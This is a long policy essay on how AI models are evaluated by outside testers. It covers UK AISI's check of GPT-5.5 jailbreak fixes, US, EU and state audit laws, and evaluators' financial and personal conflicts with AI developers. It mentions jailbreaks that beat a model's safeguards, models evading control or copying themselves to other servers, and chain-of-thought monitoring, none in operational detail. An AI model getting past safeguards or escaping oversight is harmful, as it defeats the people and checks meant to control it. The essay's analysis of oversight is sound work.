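OpenAI's assurance covers only the jailbreaks that testers had already found, so it doesn't show that the repaired system would resist new ones. If a company teaches a filter to recognise ten known attacks, a skilled attacker might still get past it with an eleventh that is worded differently. Testing for this requires skilled people to attack the repaired system afresh. UK AISI's team was unusually well placed to do so because it had beaten the previous version in six hours. If the repaired system had also failed within a day, that would have been important news.

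The immaturity of the science doesn't explain the gap. No one could have certified that GPT-5.5 was safe in every respect, but checking whether one repair had worked was a much smaller job, and the institute had just done one like it.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that the repaired safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and that no developer should decide whether to release a model this capable. The first objection is hard to dispute, but the second needs more argument because someone has to decide. A government that held up a release would need some standard for how good the safeguards must be, and British law had none. Under the rules at the time, it was enough that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards sufficient.

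### CAISI and the Commerce Department

The American institute has changed more than the British one. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and rewrote its mission. The centre kept the voluntary agreements and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also became the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, with instructions to assess foreign competitors' systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

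Under the new mission, the centre's staff look for flaws in American models and also help the companies that make them, and these two jobs can conflict. A careful tester can do both honestly, but readers may reasonably give a favourable CAISI report on an American product more scrutiny than a critical one.

Political officials also choose who runs the centre. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had lined up Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. It dropped him during onboarding, according to a Daily Signal report that Transformer cited. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, a much larger organisation, so the choice was defensible. But METR's staff would not expect a cabinet department to replace their incoming chief executive.

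The Star reported that by May the administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that were partly similar to the British approach. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. CAISI already did this kind of testing, including on GPT-5.5, and some proposals would have it license private evaluators as well. It is hard to tell how much CAISI's findings count under the framework because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

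The government can also compel companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as effectively a licensing system, because a company that knows the government can do this has good reason to volunteer.

The order doesn't establish that government evaluators judged the models dangerous. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, are both in the Commerce Department, and the department's political leaders can use those controls without a finding from CAISI. It remains unclear whether CAISI's tests influenced the decision. To settle the question, the department would have to disclose what CAISI had reported by 12 June, whether its staff had recommended withdrawal, and what had changed by 1 July. The staff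 may have found something alarming and their superiors acted on it, but they may equally have advised against the order or heard about it afterwards.

The action also matters for UK AISI because export controls restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, including a British government institute. If the US government objects, the institute may lose access to an American company's models even if the company wants to keep supplying them.

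### The EU AI Office

The European Union comes closest to giving its evaluators legal force. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. The Commission had appointed the panel's members by June 2026, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), which lists their tasks as grading the capability of general-purpose models, setting methods for assessing risk and enforcing transparency rules. The panel cannot enforce the rules itself, but it can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk, and the office then decides whether to act. Like the staff of UK AISI, the panel's members give advice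 that others may ignore, but the office they advise has legal powers.

Governments can employ evaluators directly, hire contractors, fund outside groups with grants, or leave testing to AI companies. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine criteria for choosing between these options and argues for a mixture. Governments already combine them. UK AISI has more than £15 million for research grants, and the AI Office's contract with SecureBio lets it use specialists it doesn't employ. When outsiders do the work, civil servants need enough expertise to judge its quality.

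### Who runs the tests when institutes work together

Safety institutes have tried to share their expertise through an international network, which published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did in each exercise. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the last exercise.

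Each record notes whether the institute led the work, designed new parts of it, or only translated, annotated and analysed. It also notes whether the institute ran any models itself or worked on another institute's results. Only 22 records have a documented role, because the report on the first exercise names just its three leaders.

| Exercise | Leaders | Other institutes that ran tests | Kenya's documented role |
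|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | None recorded | None recorded |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | Annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, Korea, EU AI Office | Wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated, annotated and analysed results |

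In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore's role in the language tests was the broadest. It ran two models in ten languages on its own platform, wrote the annotators' guide for judging the answers, and supplied the calculator for converting those judgements into scores. The other institutes had discussed which kinds of harm to test for, but Singapore's instruments determined what counted as an instance of each.

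Kenya, the network's only African member, went from judging answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, something only one other institute outside the leadership did. Its staff are credited as co-authors of the reports on both exercises. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

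Adan and colleagues distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it, and they describe two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. An institute can hold a lesser form of it by contributing tasks to somebody else's framework, as Kenya did. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. An evaluator with only design authority can plan a test but be unable to run it, while one with only infrastructure authority runs tests that others have devised. They place the EU AI Office's part in the third exercise in the latter category. The office has the strongest legal powers of any of the ten, but it had no documented role in designing the tests.

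This distinction mattered in the third exercise, where automated scorers disagreed with human judges between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were best able to notice when the scorer misjudged Kiswahili, but they had little say over it and no authority to fix it. India had no institute in the exercise. The records can't show that giving Kenya more control would have improved the scores.

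Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that control over design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They admit that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their evidence from the joint exercises is also limited, because a report may leave out work that an institute did and can't show whether the institute wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, didn't run any models either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Canada and Kenya may have agreed to specialise.

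Even so, the framework is useful well beyond Kenya. The pilot and the language tests used models whose weights anyone can download, so no developer could withdraw them halfway through, and the leading institutes had full control. They don't have that control over an unreleased commercial model. UK AISI has its own money and computers, and some of the best testers in the world. It knew exactly what it wanted to check about GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but it still needed OpenAI to provide a system on which the test would work.

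## How laws are giving evaluators a formal role

UK AISI had no legal right to a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI had no duty to wait for a second test. In 2026 a few American states began to legislate on outside assessment. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest frontier developers, and California and Connecticut passed laws about who does the assessing, but none of these laws lets an evaluator stop a release.

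### Four sources of authority

An evaluator's authority can come from its reputation, a contract with the developer, a government that delegates a task to it, or a law that requires the developer to undergo an assessment. Many evaluators have more than one of these sources of authority. The differences between them matter when an evaluator finds a problem and someone has to decide how to respond.

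Evaluators who rely on reputation alone cannot require anyone to act on their findings. If METR had found a dangerous ability when it tested DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek could have ignored the report. Customers, journalists or legislators might still have reacted, which is sometimes enough to make a developer act.

A contract binds a developer only to what it agreed to do. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 deal mostly with access and publication, so an evaluator can publish an adverse finding, within limits, but the finding does not oblige the company to fix the problem.

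Under delegation, a government chooses private evaluators to make a judgement on its behalf. In a strong form of this, many governments let classification societies such as Lloyd's Register inspect merchant ships for them, and a ship that loses its safety certificates can't legally make international voyages. But the inspectors have that power only because ships must carry certificates. Without such a rule, a government-approved evaluator who finds a fault has about as much power as any other respected expert.

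Finally, a law can require the developer to undergo an assessment, whoever carries it out. The law then determines what happens after a bad result, which could range from a ban on sales to a notice on a website.

Illinois has imposed the duty without choosing the auditors. California is going to choose auditors but has not imposed the duty.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the computing threshold. A company that built very capable models with less computing power would not be covered, whatever its revenue.

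From 2028 each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must address ten topics, including the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so each developer sets its own thresholds.

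Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but don't require an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer releasing a new model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did.

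In Illinois, the developer picks its own auditor, subject to rules against financial ties, and the state does not license auditors. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm that already has a few such specialists on contract would meet these requirements at least as well as METR, whose staff know the models but have much less practice with formal auditing standards.

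The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor therefore has a strong right to see documents, but the Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. If an Illinois auditor questioned a developer's account of its training, as METR questioned Anthropic's in 2025, the auditor would have to persuade the developer that the training records were reasonably necessary.

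The Act creates no quick way to settle such a dispute. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an impartial arbitration authority rule on contested requests for information, and that auditors who still can't get enough evidence be able to report that as a finding. Without these measures, a company can benefit more from withholding a document than from handing it over.

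### A breach in 2028

Suppose that a developer covered by the Act promises in its framework to repeat its biological weapons tests before releasing any substantially modified model. In March 2028 it releases an update without repeating them. The auditor finds out and delivers a report to the developer on 1 June. The Act then works as follows:

1. The report must describe the breach if it is material, explain it and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods, and the lead auditor must sign it.
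2. By 1 July the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.
3. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.
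4. The attorney general may sue. A first violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and each later one up to $3 million. Nobody else can sue under the Act.

The developer does not have to withdraw the update, run the missing tests or accept the recommendations. The attorney general would have to prove the breach in court, because the audit report isn't a legal verdict. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Act's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. If the developer had also said publicly that it was following its framework, that statement could be a further violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

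The developer could also respond by weakening its promise. The Act lets it change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the new version required biological tests only for major releases, next year's auditor would check the company against that. The March breach would still count, but the company would have learned that vague commitments are safer than precise ones. Having to justify the change in public, weeks after an embarrassing audit, would deter the company somewhat, but perhaps not much if its rivals have equally vague frameworks.

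The auditor has little influence after delivering the report. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish its findings or take them to the attorney general, and lets the developer bind it to confidentiality. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees. Even when the attorney general asks for the report, the developer may supply a redacted copy. Another section exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

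METR has more freedom to publish under its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic than an Illinois auditor will have by law. But a developer can't cancel the Illinois audit and can only choose another auditor the following year.

### California starts with the auditors

California's SB 813 creates a designation called "independent verification organization" (IVO) for auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. The law covers auditors who want the designation, and it states that developers need not hire one.

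Applicants will have to explain their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements in an audit report and poor cybersecurity.

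The law gives IVOs no right of access, so they see only what their clients agree to show them. It also doesn't require anyone to act on an adverse finding. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings. The only legal effect for developers is in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

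Earlier versions would have done much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the drafts, shows that the bill originally let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from models that fell short. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to buy this protection from lawsuits, and certifiers would have been strongly tempted to be lenient with their clients. A later draft replaced certification with a seven-member commission that would write safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that draft, lists AI safety groups among its supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. The legislature then removed the commission too, so the law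 identifies good auditors but gives developers little reason to use them.

The companion law, AB 1405, has more force, but it applies to auditors and does not penalize developers that do badly in an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, follow rules on independence, and give the company they audited a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

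SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, it would probably cover a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, but it would not cover a test of whether a model can copy itself to another server. METR does both kinds of work, so it might have to register for the first but not the second.

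In Abbott's terms, this is the closest American law has come to giving AI auditors a jurisdiction, since it will be illegal for outsiders to do the work. But AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The exemption is reasonable, because accountants already answer to a regulator with similar rules. It also means they will enter the new market with less paperwork than specialist AI auditors.

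A developer covered by the Illinois law could hire an IVO designated under California's law for its annual audit, although neither law requires this. The designation would be good evidence of the IVO's competence.

### Connecticut and other states

One section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up the state's pilot. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organizations, and a research institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues describe the organizations as expert-led bodies that will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily, so here too evaluators need their consent for access.

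A company that passes can use the result as evidence in its favour in civil lawsuits, a benefit it doesn't get if it fails. This is a milder form of the incentive that California dropped. The pilot is voluntary and limited to five organizations, so it will reveal little about how evaluators handle a hostile company, but it may show whether the promise of help in court is enough to persuade companies to take part.

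Connecticut also differs from Illinois by covering AI systems in use rather than only frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues want more evaluation of systems in use, pointing out that the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the second use may need an outside evaluation. They think most current proposals let frontier developers' concerns determine what evaluators look for, at the expense of more common harms. Some of them work for organizations that might do this wider evaluation, but their objection is fair, because even a flawless Illinois audit could provide no information about whether a hospital's chatbot gives safe advice.

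Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 commissioning a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Under an Ohio bill introduced in December 2025, the attorney general would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require external evaluators. Their role comes from a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under these rules, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth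 of the Illinois threshold.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model already assessed. They can also skip it if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

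To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of model evaluation, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. No public body grants the status, so the developer judges who meets the criteria. Under the code, evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations and chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, at least twice what UK AISI planned for its standard tests in its first year.

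The developer weighs a bad result with other evidence, so the result does not automatically block a release. If the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead or keep the model off the market. The developer also includes the result in its report to the AI Office, which can disagree with the developer's conclusion. The Commission can then demand changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. In Europe, external evaluators' findings therefore go to the most powerful regulator, although it does not have to act on them.

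### Two federal proposals

Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals in Congress that would combine delegation with a legal duty. Neither had become law by October 2026.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June, was still a discussion draft. CAISI would license IVOs, which would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI. The protection matters because a small nonprofit might not survive a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even if the nonprofit won. But fear of being sued also makes financial auditors careful, and under the draft an IVO that negligently missed an obvious danger would not have to compensate the people harmed.

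The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department. The IVOs would verify that the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks, which is harder than checking whether it has kept its own promises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop the evaluation methods and standards. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

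Both proposals would make evaluators depend on the department that used export controls against Anthropic in June. A department that can revoke an evaluator's licence has influence over the evaluator, much as a developer that can withdraw access does.

Illinois has planned for a federal law by letting a state agency designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. The agency can do this only if the federal rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

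Anthropic has asked for binding rules too. The California committee's analysis quotes Amodei's June essay, in which he compares AI models to aircraft and proposes that qualified third parties test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He says the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have the evaluator publish its own review, including its opinion of the company's redactions, and would let it disclose almost anything that isn't confidential. An evaluator would have more freedom under these terms than in Illinois. But Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. An evaluator with serious concerns about a model might still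 be unable to show that kind of risk.

### Who has to prove what

Some of the people most worried about AI think evaluators have made matters worse. In 2026 a critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that funders should stop supporting evaluations and that perhaps the whole effort should end. The critic advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and competes for some of the same donations.

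Apollo's published account of how its work would reduce risk assumes that regulations require external audits, and that they require action when an audit finds something worrying. A critic replied that no such regulations existed, and that as far as they knew no company had ever had to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. The critic also argued that evaluations were absorbing talent and money that could have gone into campaigning for those regulations.

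The critic also objected to where the burden of proof falls. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. The critic argued that companies running a research programme that might kill everyone should have to show that it won't. Evaluators reverse this burden by letting development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They also can't assure anyone that a model is safe, since UK AISI itself declines to call any system safe. A further complaint, that evaluators are too close to the companies, is more about the evaluators' money and careers than about the law.

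Several commenters thought the critic had the order of events wrong. It's difficult to pass a law requiring tests that nobody knows how to carry out. Legislators could first create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will and may produce a bureaucracy that achieves little. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory. Another commenter listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Texas, and thought evaluators had often helped get such laws passed.

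The same commenter argued that the burden of proof already lay with the public, because in countries like the United States an activity is legal until somebody persuades legislators to restrict it. American drug regulation became strict in stages. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the government didn't object in time. From 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, they also had to prove that a drug worked and wait for approval. The commenter hoped that evaluators could help AI regulation reach that stage sooner.

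One reply supported the critic with a different argument. An evaluator who truthfully tells a minister that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may leave the minister less worried about the next model than they ought to be. A run of "low risk" verdicts could well have had that effect before late 2026, though the warnings METR and UK AISI gave then were hardly reassuring.

The Illinois law answers the first half of the critic's complaint about regulation. From 2028 it will require external audits, and the auditors must have access to frontier safety expertise, a requirement that would have been hard to meet in 2022. This fits the commenters' account, but it doesn't prove that evaluators caused the law or that campaigners with the same money would have achieved less.

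The second half, about action after a worrying result, is still mostly true. An Illinois developer that fails its audit must publish the failure and might pay a fine. California and Connecticut don't require audits. Only a regulator in Europe could take a model off the market in response to a worrying result. Washington's June action against Anthropic may be an exception, if an evaluation prompted it.

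The new laws move the burden of proof only slightly. Illinois developers will have to pay someone to check their conduct and publish the result, whereas previously outsiders had to ask for permission to look. But the audit checks whether a company did what it promised, and a company can keep its promises and still build something dangerous. If the attorney general thinks a company broke a promise, the state has to prove it. Amodei's comparison with aircraft illustrates what the critic wants, since a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until it has shown the regulator that the design is safe. No American law yet requires this of AI developers, and evaluators would struggle to supply the proof if one did.

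## Money, careers and personal ties

Developers covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat work a reason to be lenient. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by taking no payment for their assessments. But they still need developers to give them access, and evaluators often used to work for a developer, could earn more by going back, and have friends there.

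### Fees and other business

METR can afford to refuse payment because its donors are generous. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments, which is more than $2 million for each of the 30 people it employed that spring, although the money may arrive over several years. METR also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, and it lists UK AISI among its donors. These ties give METR no reason to favor a developer, but they make it an awkward choice to judge how well those two bodies test models.

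Apollo has more at stake commercially, because it sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, while judging how well OpenAI's own safeguards work. A finding that existing monitoring is weak would help Apollo sell Watcher. If OpenAI became a customer, Apollo would have the opposite incentive, because it could lose the account over a harsh report. Readers of Apollo's report on OpenAI will need to know which developers buy Watcher.

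Accenture's evaluation work for Anthropic looks more like ordinary consulting. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so losing the evaluation fee would make little difference to it. The bigger conflict is its partnership with Anthropic, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to train on Claude so that they could install it for business customers. An Accenture evaluator who concluded that Claude was unsafe would be criticising a product that their colleagues help to sell.

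A conflict of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses this to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But the standard's ban on financial control applies only to the company under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking the ban. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, so OpenAI may have more reason to worry about its secrets leaking than about a biased verdict.

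### Free use of models

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models, and Gyges points out that they are the main thing these companies sell. He estimates that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and he doesn't think an organisation that takes them can call itself financially independent.

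Free tokens from AI developers are a valuable benefit, but METR cannot pay salaries with them, and it would be strange to charge an evaluator for the model it is checking. METR's use of free tokens for its general research and engineering is harder to defend, because a developer that cut them off would raise the cost of work that has nothing to do with that developer. METR could remove this pressure by paying the normal price for everything except the assessments.

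Access to unreleased models is a bigger source of pressure than money, because METR can't buy it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access, and no rule about money could. METR has admitted that its reliance on good relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions in the Frontier Risk Report.

### Donors who own shares

METR used to accept some donations from people who worked at AI companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described limits on these gifts, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is a sacrifice, because few people have as much money and as much interest in AI safety as Anthropic's early employees.

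METR's ban, as worded, doesn't cover outside investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending it to donors, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Gyges describes a less direct link through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which he describes as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's principal donors have invested in Anthropic, and it funded ARC, from which METR split off. METR's recent income also includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the money was intended for METR from the start, but concedes that he can't prove it.

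Some organisations rely on Coefficient Giving much more directly. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit, and METR used a measure based on its capabilities index to track Anthropic's progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, with smaller ones in between. Epoch would struggle to replace a donor that large. METR is better able to offend a donor because it has many.

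Someone who owns part of Anthropic and also gives away a fortune to reduce the risks of AI might gain financially from a reassuring report and feel vindicated by an alarming one, so it isn't obvious which result these donors would want. That uncertainty is a reason to disclose the investments rather than refuse the money. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require donors' stakes in AI companies to be disclosed, and such a requirement would be easy to add.

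### Evaluators' own shares

Evaluators' own shareholdings create a more obvious conflict. Barnes, who left OpenAI before running METR, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She had also signed an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, though legal advice later persuaded her that the agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses. Until then, the head of an organisation that evaluated OpenAI had formally promised not to criticise it, and a disclosure form covering only shares would not have revealed that promise.

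Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their equity. A complete ban on hiring shareholders would therefore exclude many of the people who know the companies best. Recusal until the shares are sold is more practical, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse such a rule, which would also cover shares held by immediate family. Anthropic's planned stock market listing should make the rule easier to follow, since former employees will eventually be able to sell to anyone.

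### Jobs before and after

People, including Barnes and Brundage, have moved from AI developers to evaluators since the field began. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI as its research director, and Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Staff also come from funders, such as Ajeya Cotra, who directed AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and is now on METR's technical staff.

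Others have left evaluators and safety institutes for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo led a paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. Both then went to OpenAI, which fired them in the autumn of 2026.

People usually worry that evaluators will go easy on a company that might hire them. OpenAI had nearly the opposite complaint about Korbak and Balesni, that they had mishandled its sensitive information. Whoever is right about the dismissals, former evaluators can keep their old loyalties after joining a company, which may make the company easier for outsiders to understand.

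Pay gives people a reason to move to AI companies. The general US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, about the same as the £145,000 ceiling for most UK AISI staff. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, but it has no shares to offer, and shares in a fast-growing company can be worth far more than the salary.

AEF-1 does little about any of this. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who resigned last week, finished a consulting contract last month or has a job offer in hand can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each kind of gap:

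- METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but its checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- The Frontier Risk Report's checklist did not mention that Cunningham had recently worked at OpenAI.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

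The job talks are the most serious of the three. Cunningham and Hewitt brought useful knowledge, and readers only needed to know where it came from, but someone negotiating a job with Anthropic stands to gain from pleasing the company while the assessment is under way. Accountants' professional rules require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell their firm and stop working on that client's audit. METR went beyond AEF-1 by disclosing the talks, but readers still have to guess how much they mattered. Another evaluator could have taken over that part of the work.

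### Friends in the same building

In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. Drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, Kalkar and colleagues report that many evaluators have similar ties, and worry that this may lead them to think alike.

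METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, in some of its early work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. An accounting firm with a similar history would expect questions about it, though these ties don't mean that Karnofsky has influenced METR's reports.

Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic under the accountants' standard. He notes that an auditor would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that the managers who control an auditor's career should have no such history either. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This is one of his better ideas, because an outside firm could check private relationships without publishing them, and readers wouldn't have to rely on METR's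 own view of which friendships matter.

Shared offices also help evaluators get the candid answers they need from company employees, because people are more open with someone they know. METR would probably learn less about Anthropic if it sent in strangers, though strangers might find it easier to write an unwelcome conclusion.

### How much of the charge holds

Gyges makes the strongest case that evaluators depend on the people they judge. He thinks METR was never meaningfully independent of Anthropic, and considers Amodei's comparison of METR's staff to bank supervisors a malicious lie. An evaluator that lacks independence could report every number correctly and still favor the company when the evidence is unclear, as it often is.

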